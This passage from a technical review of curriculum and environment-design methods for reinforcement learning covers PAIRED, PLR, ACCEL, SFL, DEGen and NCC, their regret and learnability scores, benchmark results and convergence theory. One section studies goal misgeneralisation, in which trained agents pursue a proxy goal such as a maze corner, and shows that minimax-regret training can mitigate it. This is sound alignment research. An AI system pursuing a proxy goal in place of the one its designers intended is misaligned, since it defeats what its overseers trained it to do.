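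The same paper also introduces REPAIRED, which combines a curator with PAIRED's trained teacher. The protagonist and antagonist play each new level without training on it, and the teacher learns from the difference between their returns. Each student then trains on levels from its own buffer. Since the teacher and the curators all maximise regret, B is zero and the equilibrium guarantee holds for any replay rate.

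### What happened in mazes and car racing

In the 2021 comparison, students trained for 250 million steps on mazes with up to 25 walls or for 5 million steps on random tracks, with ten runs per method. The table gives average returns on the eight test mazes and the 20 Formula One tracks.

| Method | Test mazes | Formula One tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
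| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

On the tracks, Robust PLR beat PLR by a wide and statistically significant margin despite half as many gradient updates. In the mazes, its advantage was significant only after 500 million steps of training, which gave it as many updates as PLR and raised its average to 0.7. The benefit of training on less data is therefore much clearer in car racing.

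Well before 250 million steps, both forms of PLR did better on the test mazes than PAIRED had after 3 billion steps in 2020. However, the 2020 students trained with more walls and saw less of the maze. With 50 walls in the 2021 setup, training on random levels worked almost as well as replay.

Counting steps also understates the computing time replay needed. On the same type of GPU, 250 million steps took about 40 hours with random levels, 100 hours with PLR and 160 hours with PAIRED. In the same GPU time, an agent could have trained on random levels for two and a half times as many steps as with PLR. The paper doesn't report that comparison for the mazes with 25 walls.

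REPAIRED did far better on the tracks than PAIRED, whose teacher had exploited a protagonist that fell behind, but it still did worse than training on random tracks. Robust PLR, which used the same kind of buffer with a random generator, scored 534 to REPAIRED's 293. REPAIRED also trained a second student, so the generator isn't the only difference, but it seems that a good curator can only partly make up for a generator that supplies poor levels.

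### Why random search did so well, and when it should fail

The researchers suggest that regret may have a "low effective dimensionality" in these environments. A maze has 169 squares, but how much a student can learn from it may depend mostly on a few features, such as the length of the route and the number of dead ends. Random generation covers many combinations of those features without having to place any particular wall correctly. The experiments didn't measure effective dimensionality, so this explanation remains a plausible guess. A selector can also switch levels immediately when the student improves, while a trained generator adapts only as fast as its gradient updates allow.

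Random search also samples many levels. If episodes last at most 250 steps, 250 million steps is at least a million episodes. If half of them use new levels, and one random level in 5,000 has some useful structure, the student will come across about a hundred such levels, and the curator can replay each of them many times.

The argument fails when useful levels are much rarer than that. According to the 2021 paper, random search is likely to become ineffective in more complex environments with more parameters, because a curator can only select from the levels the generator proposes. The problem gets worse as the student improves, since a smaller share of random levels will still be hard enough to teach it anything.

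### ACCEL: editing the levels that worked

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) added mutation to Robust PLR. After the student has trained on a replayed level, the method, ACCEL, makes a few random changes to the level, such as adding or removing walls or moving the goal. The student plays the edited level without training on it, and ACCEL adds it to the buffer if its estimated regret is high. ACCEL can later edit that level again, so useful structures build up over time. In the main maze experiments, ACCEL began with empty rooms.

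ACCEL relies on similar levels having similar regret. One extra wall can violate this assumption by sealing off the goal, but such a level gets a low score and never enters the buffer. Edits therefore only need to produce good levels more often than random sampling would. They can also produce several levels that look the same from the starting square but require the student to go in different directions, which discourages memorising a route.

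In mazes with up to 60 walls, ACCEL's students solved nearly all the test mazes after 20,000 updates, while Robust PLR's solved just under 80%. Both figures leave out the best and worst quarters of the results. In mazes of 51 by 51 squares, far larger than any in training, ACCEL's students solved 53% and Robust PLR's solved 25%, averaged over five runs. Students from the other methods failed.

The difference was larger on the walking robot, whose terrain had eight adjustable parameters. Over ten runs, ACCEL reached almost 75% of the best possible score, nearly three times Robust PLR's result. Much of the random terrain was probably useless for learning, and students may have learned to stand still on it to avoid the penalty for falling.

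When Parker-Holder and colleagues removed the simple starting levels but kept the edits, performance on the robot dropped noticeably, while in the mazes the edits mattered more. Some of ACCEL's advantage on the robot therefore came from starting with easy levels. Such levels may be hard to provide in other environments, since a level that is easy for the student can be complicated to design.

ACCEL and POET both evolve obstacle courses, but ACCEL selects them by estimated regret instead of a hand-set range of returns, and it trains a single agent. It produced courses of similar difficulty using less than 0.5% of the environment steps POET used. On a varied set of extremely difficult courses, ACCEL's agents succeeded 12% of the time and Robust PLR's 1%. ACCEL's agents also had low success rates on six courses modelled on ones that POET's specialists had solved. That comparison favours POET,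 because its specialists practised on one fixed version of each course, whereas the test generated a new version for every attempt. But specialists may well be able to solve courses that a generalist can't.

### Levels written as code

Mutating a few parameters can't add a skill that the parameters don't affect. In Craftax, a survival game in which players need tools to make better tools, a random seed determines the terrain but not how skills depend on one another. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* compared several methods that select among seeds, including PLR, and none beat training without a curriculum, which had an average return of 41.59.

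The paper's own method, DiCode, has a language model write levels as Python programs. A program can place resources, give the student equipment, change the rules of combat and set a goal. To create a new level, DiCode goes through four steps:

1. It picks a parent level that the student solves at least half the time and whose existing offspring are all still too hard. Among these, it favours levels with high learnability, which is p(1 − p) for a success rate of p.
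2. The language model reads a description of the parent and the student's recent results, then describes a new level.
3. The model turns the description into code.
4. A short trial run filters out programs that crash.

The student spends 20% of its steps in the real game and the rest on new levels and on old ones that PLR selects. It also gets a large bonus for completing a level's goal. Without the bonus, it kept collecting the game's easy rewards and ignored the goal, which made the level look harder to the language model than it was.

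After 2 billion steps, DiCode's average return over eight runs was 48.55, about 17% above the best baseline. Its students made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best baseline, and defeated gnome warriors in 15%, which students of the other methods never did. The methods are compared by game steps, so the comparison excludes the compute used to run a 235-billion-parameter language model.

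The language model helped only when it had information about the student. Without the parent level and the student's results, the average return fell to 41.12, no better than ordinary training. The average return was 42.82 when the model could choose goals but not change the world. Choosing parent levels at random still gave 46.44, but the success rate against gnome warriors fell below 1%, so careful selection mattered most for the hardest skills. Smaller language models also did worse. DiCode is limited to the game engine's mechanics, and each new game needs its own programming interface.

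### Selecting tasks and levels together

Most of these methods keep the task fixed and vary the level, but *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert et al., 2025) varies both with a system called ATLAS. A task in ATLAS is a sequence of instructions such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square", and a level is a set of rooms with objects and doors. If the system draws tasks and levels independently, a task may require a red door in a level that has no doors, and only 2.7% of random pairs were solvable.

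Students trained on random level-task pairs solved almost none of 150 hand-designed problems. Students trained with Robust PLR and ACCEL, which scored each pair as a unit, did far better, and the share of solvable pairs in the two methods' buffers rose towards 100%. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues drew tasks that mentioned only objects present in the level, 83.4% of pairs were solvable, and random sampling caught up with both methods at a success rate of around 92%. Most of the benefit of selecting pairs in this environment therefore came from filtering out impossible problems.

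In this environment, selecting from random pairs evidently worked even though only 2.7% of them were solvable. ACCEL learned faster early on, but by the end Robust PLR had about the same success rate on the hand-designed problems.

ACCEL worked best when it edited both the task and the level, and when it made many edits at once. Performance was about 40% lower with single edits than with the usual seven to ten, while increasing the number to 20 made almost no difference. Small changes keep a problem close to one that worked, but a single edit evidently changed too little to produce new problems.

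In two-player games, a curriculum can also select opponents and levels as pairs. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) keeps a separate buffer of high-regret levels for each opponent in a population. Choosing the hardest opponent and the hardest level separately could miss the most useful combination, because a level that is easy against most opponents may be difficult against one.

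## Scoring a level when the best possible return is unknown

PAIRED, Robust PLR and ACCEL all aim for levels with high regret, but none measures regret exactly. Averaging a few episodes gives a fair estimate of the student's return. The best possible return is harder to find because it is a maximum over all policies, so finding it means solving the level perfectly. In a plain maze, a path-finding algorithm can do that almost instantly. In most other tasks, the only general method is to train a policy on the level until it stops improving, which is too slow when a teacher may have to score millions of levels. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) describe exact regret as intractable in all but the simplest tasks in *No Regrets*.

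### Four substitutes and what they cost

Positive value loss (PVL) needs only the critic and one episode. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* proposed it as a replacement for PLR's original score:

PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max( Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k , 0 )

δ_k = r_k + γV(s_{k+1}) − V(s_k)

T is the length of the episode, r_k is the reward at step k, and V is the critic's estimate of the remaining return. δ_k measures how much better step k turned out than the critic predicted, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later values of δ lose weight. If γ and λ are both 1, the inner sum is the return from step t onwards minus the critic's prediction at step t. In that case, if the critic predicts 0.5 throughout an episode and the student earns 0.82 at the end, PVL is 0.32. If the student fails, the difference is negative and PVL is 0, whereas PLR's original score would be 0.5.

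PVL adds almost no computation, because PPO usually calculates these sums anyway. But it compares the student's return with the return its critic predicts, instead of the best possible return. If a student always takes the same long route and its critic has learned to predict the resulting return, PVL is zero even if a much shorter route exists.

Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) replaces the latest return with R_max, the highest return the student has ever had on the level:

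MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(s_t))

This requires storing one number per level, and a good route still counts after the student stops taking it. But on a new level, R_max comes from very few attempts and is zero if they all failed. The formula also assumes that the reward comes at the end of the episode. Where rewards came throughout, as in car racing, the 2021 researchers used R_max − V(s_0) instead. Samvelyan warns that both scores can direct training towards levels where the student does badly because of chance.

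PAIRED uses the antagonist's return in place of the best possible return. This requires training a second student, and the estimated regret is zero on any level that is still too hard for both students.

The most direct way to estimate a level's best possible return is to train a new policy on that level and use the return it achieves. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) describes a 2022 method, FARR, that does this with PPO. Its regret estimate is close to the true regret when training succeeds, but every score requires a full training run, so a fixed training budget allows either a few accurate scores or many poor ones. Training from scratch is also most likely to fail on the hardest levels, which a policy may be able to learn only after practising on easier ones.

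### Scores that favoured mastered levels

PVL and MaxMC became the standard scores because they take little compute. Rutherford and colleagues tested them on JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot uses laser distance readings to reach a goal on a small map with obstacles. They took the best student trained by PLR with MaxMC and collected 2,500 random levels, 250 for each tenth of the range of the student's success rates. The student then played every level in ten parallel runs of 512 steps, and they compared the average scores with its success rates.

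MaxMC did not correlate with learnability, p(1 − p), and correlated slightly with the success rate p. PVL correlated weakly with learnability but was so noisy that many mastered levels scored as high as useful ones. These results came from one student in one environment, but the levels that the methods stored during training fit the same pattern. Students were spending much of their training on levels they could already solve, with an average success rate of about 85% in PLR's buffers and about 95% in ACCEL's. Average learnability was 0.01 or 0.02 in all of the buffers, compared with 0.01 for randomly generated levels.

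Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor value estimates are to blame. The robot sees only its surroundings, so the critic has trouble telling a hard map from an easy one. A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that success earns 1 and failure 0, that γ and λ are 1, and that the critic's prediction stays constant during an episode. An accurate critic predicts p, the success rate on that particular level. A critic that cannot tell levels apart predicts the average over all of them, say 0.6. For levels that the student has solved at least once, the average scores are:

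| Success rate | PVL, accurate critic | PVL, critic always predicts 0.6 | MaxMC, accurate critic | MaxMC, critic always predicts 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.4 |

With an accurate critic, PVL equals learnability and MaxMC equals regret. With the uninformed critic, PVL is proportional to the success rate, so mastered levels score highest, and MaxMC is the same for every level the student has solved at least once. Real critics receive more information about the level as an episode goes on, so their scores should fall somewhere between these two cases.

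If the estimates are at fault, a more accurate measure of regret should work well. Rutherford and colleagues tested this in JaxNav by admitting only solvable levels and choosing those with the highest failure rate, 1 − p, where p is the success rate. In that setting, the failure rate is close to true regret. The resulting students did as well as those trained by the paper's new method, and better than those trained with PVL or MaxMC. When the researchers also admitted unsolvable levels, the same score did badly, because unsolvable levels always receive the maximum score of 1. These results support regret as a target, but the failure rate isn't a practical score, since a builder often cannot check which levels are solvable.

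### Where p(1 − p) comes from

Learnability avoids both the critic and the solvability check. Suppose a level has only two outcomes, worth 1 and 0, and the student succeeds with probability p. The average result is p. A success differs from this by 1 − p and a failure by p, so the variance of the result is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variance is zero when the student always succeeds or always fails, and it peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. Policy gradient methods learn from the difference between each result and the expected result, so they learn nothing from a level with zero variance.

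Rutherford and colleagues also interpret p(1 − p) as an expected improvement, where p is the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − p is the room left to improve. They took the formula from Tzannetos and colleagues (2023), who proved for two simple kinds of learner that choosing the task with the highest p(1 − p) gives the greatest expected improvement at the next step.

On a solvable pass-fail level where a perfect policy always succeeds, regret is 1 − p. Learnability is therefore regret multiplied by the success rate:

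| Success rate | Learnability | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

Regret and learnability are both higher for a level the student solves half the time than for one it solves 90% of the time, but they differ on hard levels. A level solved 10% of the time has nine times the regret of one solved 90% of the time, but the same learnability. A solvable level that the student always fails has the highest possible regret and zero learnability.

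### Sampling For Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues' method, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), repeats four steps. The numbers here are the paper's defaults:

1. Generate 5,000 random levels.
2. Let the current student play each one for 2,000 steps without training, starting a new episode whenever one ends. The share of episodes it completes successfully is the estimate of p.
3. Calculate p(1 − p) for each level and keep the 1,000 highest.
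4. Make 50 training updates, each on 256 levels. Half of these come from the stored levels, with equal probability, and half are new random ones. Then discard the stored levels and start again.

SFL has no staleness term because it never keeps a score for long. The best settings varied by environment. In JaxNav, the researchers trained only on the 100 levels they kept, while in mazes an even mix of kept and random levels worked slightly better.

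In JaxNav, each round of SFL uses 5,000 × 2,000 = 10 million steps to score levels and about 6.6 million to train on them. The scoring added little time on a simulator that runs thousands of levels in parallel on a graphics processor, partly because it requires no gradients. A JaxNav run took 46 minutes with SFL, 42 with PLR and 84 with Robust PLR. With four robots per map, however, SFL took about 25 hours and ACCEL about 18. SFL would be far slower on a simulator without this parallelism.

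SFL did better than PLR and ACCEL in JaxNav, with one robot or four. In mazes, most methods had similar results on the human-designed levels, but SFL was clearly ahead on the levels where each student did worst, taken from a large random set. SFL also beat PLR and random levels in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world whose rules and goals change from task to task, even though the researchers shortened its training there to equalise computing time. The comparisons used five or ten runs per method, and PLR and ACCEL had received more tuning runs than SFL.

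SFL differs from PLR in more than its score, so the researchers also tested the methods with different scores. PLR and ACCEL improved when they used learnability instead of MaxMC, and SFL got worse when it used PVL. The score therefore explains at least part of the difference in performance.

Much of SFL's benefit comes from excluding levels the student never or always solves. A score that treated every success rate strictly between 0 and 1 as equally good beat PLR and ACCEL in JaxNav and PLR in XLand-Minigrid, though by less than SFL did. In JaxNav, the score worked best when it peaked at a success rate of 0.6 instead of 0.5, and did badly when it peaked at 0.99. A score that was highest for levels the student rarely solved, which approximates regret, matched learnability in JaxNav but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid.

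### What a count of successes misses

SFL has to estimate p from a few attempts. If the student solves a level 2% of the time, ten attempts produce no success with probability 0.98^10, or about 82%. The estimated learnability is then zero, the same as for an impossible level. The student would need 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. If the student succeeds once in ten attempts, the estimated learnability is 0.09, more than four times the true value of 0.02.

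This hardly matters for a single level, because a level with a true learnability of 0.02 would not be on the list anyway. It matters more when every level that requires a particular skill is that hard. The student then trains on other levels of middling difficulty and may never practise the skill. This objection to learnability is raised by So and colleagues, who point out that a level can be possible even though the current student always fails it.

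Their alternative applies to tasks in which the student only has to stay safe, such as keeping a hopping robot from falling into a gap. Staying safe earns the best possible return, and nothing in the simulation is random, so a single safe episode establishes the best return for that level. A classifier trained on these results estimates on which other levels it is possible to stay safe. The student then practises on a mixture of ordinary random levels, levels not yet marked as possible, and previously solved levels on which it is now likely to fail. On the hard levels, this method's coverage was over 50% higher than that of the best existing method. The comparison included SFL, PAIRED, FARR and ACCEL, but with only three runs each.

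Like Goal GAN's band of success rates, learnability also assumes that outcomes are not due to luck. It further assumes that they are pass or fail. For graded returns, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using their variance instead.

### Building the level while the student explores it

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, from January 2026, returns to regret with a new estimate and a new kind of trained teacher. Three of its four authors also worked on *No Regrets*. The teacher, called DEGen, starts with an empty grid and a student at a random position. Before the student's first move, the teacher fills the squares in the student's 5 by 5 view one at a time, choosing a square and then what to put there. After each step the student takes, the teacher fills any new squares in view before the student moves again. It can't change squares it has already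 filled.

This makes it easier to tell which of the teacher's choices mattered. The estimated regret is an average over the episode's steps, so the teacher can receive each step's share soon after the choices that led to it. The teacher also makes no choices about squares the student never sees. The student's randomness makes the levels more varied as well.

PVL and MaxMC made poor rewards for this teacher, and its students did no better than students trained on random levels. PVL is high when the student does better than expected, whereas on a challenging level it will tend to do worse. The paper's replacement is maximised negative advantage (MNA). It starts from the return that the student could expect from step t, as estimated m steps later:

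E_m(t) = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^(m−1) r_{t+m−1} + γ^m V(s_{t+m})

This adds the rewards actually received over those m steps to the critic's estimate of what remains. The estimated regret over n steps is the highest of these figures so far minus the latest:

G_n(t) = max over m ≤ n of E_m(t) − E_n(t)

Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.5 at the start of a maze, rises to 0.8 when the student sees the goal down a corridor, and falls to 0.2 after it takes a wrong turn. With no discounting and no rewards yet, the estimated regret is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In a deterministic maze, another policy could have repeated the student's moves until it saw the goal and then avoided the wrong turn, so a return of 0.8 was possible if the critic is right. An episode in which the estimate only rises has an estimated regret of zero.

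MNA combines these figures over all n, giving less weight to larger n, and averages the result over the episode:

MNA = C × (1/T) Σ_t (1 − λ) Σ_n λ^n G_n(t)

C is 1 if the student has ever solved the level and 0 otherwise, so MNA, like learnability, is zero on levels the student has never solved. Without C, an impossible level could score highly if the critic wrongly predicted success. After even one success, though, a level can score highly no matter how rarely the student solves it. MNA also still depends on the critic, which Rutherford and colleagues identified as the weak point of the older scores.

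### How the new estimate compares with learnability

The 2026 paper compared the methods in three environments, with eight runs each and the same number of student updates. The first was the usual maze. The second added a key and a locked door. In random mazes the student can usually walk around the door, but the test mazes always required the student to unlock it. The third was a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The table gives mean solve rates on human-designed test levels.

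| Method and score | Plain mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| SFL | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| PLR, PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| PLR, MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| PLR, MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL, PVL | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| ACCEL, MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| DEGen, MNA | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.49 |

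In the mazes with a key, PLR with PVL or MaxMC did far worse than training on random levels. Changing only the score raised PLR's solve rate from 0.29 to 0.84, a much larger increase than DEGen's further gain to 0.93. The older scores were therefore the main problem at this size. In plain mazes, the difference between SFL and PLR with MNA is within the margin of error.

The dynamic teacher mattered more in larger mazes. With 17 by 17 training mazes, DEGen scored 0.78 and PLR with MNA scored 0.77. At 21 by 21, DEGen scored 0.80, while PLR fell to 0.43 and ACCEL to 0.31. The researchers did not test SFL at these sizes. DEGen took about 26 hours per run, compared with 11 for SFL and 7 for PLR. In small mazes, a replay method therefore gives nearly the same result in much less time.

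In Sokoban, MNA did no better than MaxMC with PLR and much worse with ACCEL. One unreachable box makes a puzzle impossible, so most random levels are unsolvable, and the solvable ones tend to be hard. The paper suggests that MaxMC works better when most levels with a score above zero are difficult, because its bias toward easier levels then does less harm.

SFL's near-total failure in Sokoban may have a related cause. If the student hardly ever solves a random puzzle, few levels will have an estimated learnability above zero, and SFL will fill the rest of its list with useless levels. It also discards its list every round, while PLR and ACCEL can keep a rare useful puzzle and return to it. Nobody has tested this explanation. SFL might also do better with tuning, since the researchers reused their maze settings for Sokoban.

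### Choosing between regret and learnability

The argument for learnability is that a builder can observe what it measures, without needing a critic or knowing what a perfect policy could do. In every environment in the 2024 experiments, it beat the regret estimates then in use. It also concentrates training on levels where the student both succeeds and fails. The score resembling regret did poorly in XLand-Minigrid, which suggests that always preferring the hardest solvable levels can slow learning even when the ranking is roughly right.

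Regret comes with the minimax guarantee, and it justifies practising hard levels to which learnability gives little weight. When Rutherford and colleagues could measure regret almost exactly, it did as well as learnability, so their results count against the estimates PVL and MaxMC more than against regret itself. The 2026 results strengthen this reading, because a better estimate of regret beat SFL by a wide margin where the test required a skill that random levels seldom teach.

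However, that margin doesn't isolate the effect of the score, because MNA ran inside PLR, ACCEL and DEGen, while learnability ran only inside SFL, which selects and replaces levels differently. A direct test would train on the mazes with a key, using learnability and MNA in the same version of PLR. Rutherford and colleagues made this kind of comparison with MaxMC, but the 2026 paper did not repeat it with MNA.

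Regret and learnability are also not the only candidates. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, score a level by how far one provisional training update on it moves the student's weights:

S = (1/α) ‖w_new − w_old‖²

Here w stands for the weights and α for the step size. This quantity approximates the expected gain in return on that level from a small step straight up the gradient. The method's average solve rate across 12 test mazes was more than 12% higher than that of PLR or ACCEL, and the method also led in the survival game Craftax. One weakness of the formula is that an update based on a few lucky or unlucky episodes can be large without improving the student. Yuan and colleagues call the derivation idealised, and did not compare their method with SFL.

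On present evidence, SFL is a sensible choice when outcomes are pass or fail, the simulator is fast, and random levels are often ones the student can solve at least some of the time. A builder can check the last condition before training by having an early student play a few thousand random levels several times each. If it solves almost none of them even once, SFL has little to select from, and the builder needs easier starting levels, a method that stores the rare useful levels it finds, or a teacher that can construct levels.

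## What minimax regret guarantees and where the guarantee stops

The main reason to score levels by regret instead of learnability is the guarantee that comes with minimax regret. PAIRED's theorems show that a minimax regret policy succeeds on every solvable level if the rewards meet certain conditions. Later work found that the same guarantee can stop an agent from learning the wrong goal. It also found that training may never reach a minimax regret policy, and that some minimax regret policies are of little use.

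### Learning the wrong goal

Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earn almost the same reward, so training barely favours one over the other. If the mouse has learned to go to the corner, it will run there efficiently in a new maze and ignore cheese elsewhere. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new situations but uses them to pursue a proxy goal that matched the true goal in training.

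In 2022, Langosco and colleagues proposed a partly formal definition, under which a policy misgeneralises if its actions are better explained as goal-directed than as undirected and it earns a low true reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they left "low" undefined.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, made the problem precise by sorting levels into two kinds:

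- On a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is one example.
- On a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible true return.

Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a share β of deployment. Misgeneralisation is most likely when α is close to 0 and matters most when β is close to 1.

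Ordinary training maximises the average return, here between 0 and 1, over a fixed distribution of levels. It rarely finds the exact best policy, so suppose it ends within ε of the best average. The first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, some policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly meets this standard in training but falls more than βC short of the best true return in deployment. Such a policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on distinguishing ones, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α and ε are both 0.01, β is 1 and C is 0.8, it loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.8 in deployment. Ordinary training can end with such a policy, but whether it does depends on what the network tends to learn.

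The second theorem states that a policy whose worst-case expected regret is within ε of the lowest possible value also comes within ε of the best return on any deployment distribution. The theorem assumes that the student sees the whole level and can learn the best behaviour for each one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero and this policy's is at most ε. The teacher could have chosen the deployment distribution, so the regret there cannot exceed the worst case. No other policy comes within ε of the best return on every distribution. If the teacher finds only levels within η of the highest regret, the bound loosens to ε + η.

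The comparison makes minimax regret look slightly better than it should, because the same ε is much harder to reach under the second theorem. The corner-seeking mouse is within 0.01 of the best average return, but its worst-case regret may be close to 1. To bring worst-case regret down to 0.01, a student must nearly master every level. Levels that reveal the proxy goal must also be available in training, with a correct reward on them.

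### Mice, cheese and keys

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of maze, each on a 13 by 13 grid that the student could see in full:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy goal is the top left corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the proxy goal is the dish. The dish appears six times in the student's input and the cheese once, which biases the student towards the dish.
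- In Keys and Chests, opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to collect every key. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and detours for spare keys waste time.

The researchers varied α from 0.001% to 10% and compared domain randomisation with Robust PLR and ACCEL. They ran the two regret methods with two estimates of regret. One subtracted the student's latest average return from its highest return so far on the level, much as MaxMC does. The other, an oracle, calculated the best possible return with a path-finding algorithm.

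Students trained with domain randomisation misgeneralised until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Below those shares, they still did well on non-distinguishing levels and still reached the corner or the dish on distinguishing ones, so they had kept their abilities but learned the wrong goal. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret method was robust at 1%. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three environments at every share above zero.

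The regret methods did better because they trained on distinguishing levels far more often than the generator produced them. If 0.001% of generated levels were distinguishing, the generator would have produced only about 16 of them during an ACCEL run in either cheese environment. But ACCEL's edits never changed whether the cheese was in the corner or on the dish, so an edited copy of a distinguishing level was nearly always distinguishing too. ACCEL could therefore fill its buffer with such copies.

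If the generator never produced a distinguishing level, Robust PLR and this version of ACCEL had none to copy. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese anywhere still succeeded. The teacher therefore needs some way to reach distinguishing levels, and a designer who doesn't suspect a particular proxy goal may not think to allow the edits that would expose it.

Regret methods also failed when their estimates were poor. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the ordinary estimate did worse than domain randomisation. Students seldom got a high return by chance on levels with only three chests, so the highest recorded return was well below what was possible. If a student has always made the same detours for spare keys, its highest and latest returns are about equal, so its estimated regret is close to zero. ACCEL then filled its buffer with other levels, and its edits made the error worse.

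Domain randomisation improved only slightly with more training. In Cheese on a Dish, it gradually stopped misgeneralising at a share of 0.1% after 200 million steps. At lower shares, it did not match in 1.5 billion steps what most regret methods achieved in 200 million. The regret methods took about twice as long per run for the same number of steps, which is too little to explain the difference. But when the dish appeared only once in the input, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at low shares, so the thresholds depend heavily on how strongly the network's input favours the proxy goal.

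A minimax adversary did not help. For most values of α in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels in the adversary's buffer were unsolvable, compared with 18% of the generator's non-distinguishing levels. Students trained with it did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

### Why two neural networks may never settle

All of this assumes that training finds a policy close to minimax regret. The fork from the beginning, where the student guesses which arm hides the goal, shows why that is hard. If the student goes left with probability p and the teacher puts the goal on the left with probability q, the expected regret is

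p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

This payoff is linear in p for a fixed q, and linear in q for a fixed p. The minimax theorem therefore applies, since it covers games whose payoff is convex (bowl-shaped or straight) for the player who minimises it and concave (dome-shaped or straight) for the player who maximises it. The equilibrium is at p = q = 0.5.

Even here, simple gradient steps do not reach the equilibrium. Suppose both players move at the same time by 0.1 times the slope, starting from p = 0.7 and q = 0.5. The teacher moves q to 0.46, then to 0.42, while the student slowly lowers p. When p reaches 0.5, q is far below 0.5, so the student keeps lowering p. As the updates continue, p and q circle the equilibrium, and their distance from it grows by about 2% per round.

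When the student and teacher are neural networks, they adjust weights instead of probabilities, and regret is neither convex in the student's weights nor concave in the teacher's. Either network can get stuck where no small change to its weights helps but a large one would. The minimax theorem no longer applies, so an equilibrium in the weights may not exist, and even if one does, gradient training is not generally guaranteed to find it.

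Dennis and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their proofs by treating the student as a player who picks from a finite list of deterministic policies. Monette and colleagues argue that this is not a reasonable model of PAIRED's actual training, and that the game is better treated as an optimisation problem over network weights.

### A teacher with one probability per level

Their own method, NCC (short for "nonconvex-concave"), replaces the teacher's network with a list of probabilities, one for each of N stored levels. The objective is

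min over w, max over y of Σ_i y_i Regret(π_w, θ_i) + c H(y)

Here w is the student's weights, y_i is the probability of training on level θ_i, H(y) is the entropy of those probabilities, and c is a positive constant. The student's side of the game is still non-convex, but the teacher's side is now strongly concave, so it has a single peak. ADD, the diffusion method, also rewards entropy over levels, but it generates them with a neural network, so Monette and colleagues group its game with PAIRED's.

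At the fork, a teacher without the entropy term would switch from always right to always left as soon as p fell below 0.5. With the term included and c set to 0.2, the teacher's best reply changes gradually as the student's p changes. It puts the goal on the left 12% of the time when p is 0.7 and 38% when p is 0.55.

In each round, NCC scores every stored level with the current student, moves the probabilities towards the levels with higher scores, and adjusts them so that none is negative and they add up to 1. Meanwhile, the student trains for one step on levels drawn with those probabilities. The teacher's learning rate is much higher than the student's (0.01 against 0.0001 in two of the three test environments), so the teacher can stay close to its best response while the student changes slowly.

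Monette and colleagues prove that, at some point in training, this procedure reaches a policy at which the worst-case objective is almost flat, meaning that its gradient with respect to the student's weights is smaller than a chosen ε. The proof assumes that:

- the number of levels, the length of episodes and the size of rewards are all finite;
- the student's network is smooth and gives every action at least some minimum probability;
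- the teacher gives every level at least some minimum probability;
- the two learning rates and the batch size are set according to formulas in the theorem.

The number of rounds needed grows in proportion to 1/ε⁴ when ε is small, so halving ε can take 16 times as many.

This is the first convergence guarantee in the field, but it is weaker than the one PAIRED's theorems describe at equilibrium. The theorem guarantees only that the objective is almost flat at one of the policies found during training, which need not be the last. That policy may be a local optimum, with a worst-case regret far above the lowest possible value. A student that almost never reaches any goal can also meet this condition, because it has hardly any gradient to follow. The guarantee also covers only the stored levels (4,000 in the experiments), not the 10^47 or more possible mazes.

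The working version of NCC departs from the theorem in several ways:

| | In the proof | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | One plain gradient step per round | PPO with an adaptive optimiser |
| Stored levels | Never change | Usually replaced when new levels score higher |
| Score | Regret or negative return | Any, including learnability |
| Network | Smooth activation functions | Any |

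Monette and colleagues made some of these changes because following the theory more closely gave worse results.

### Learnability for graded returns

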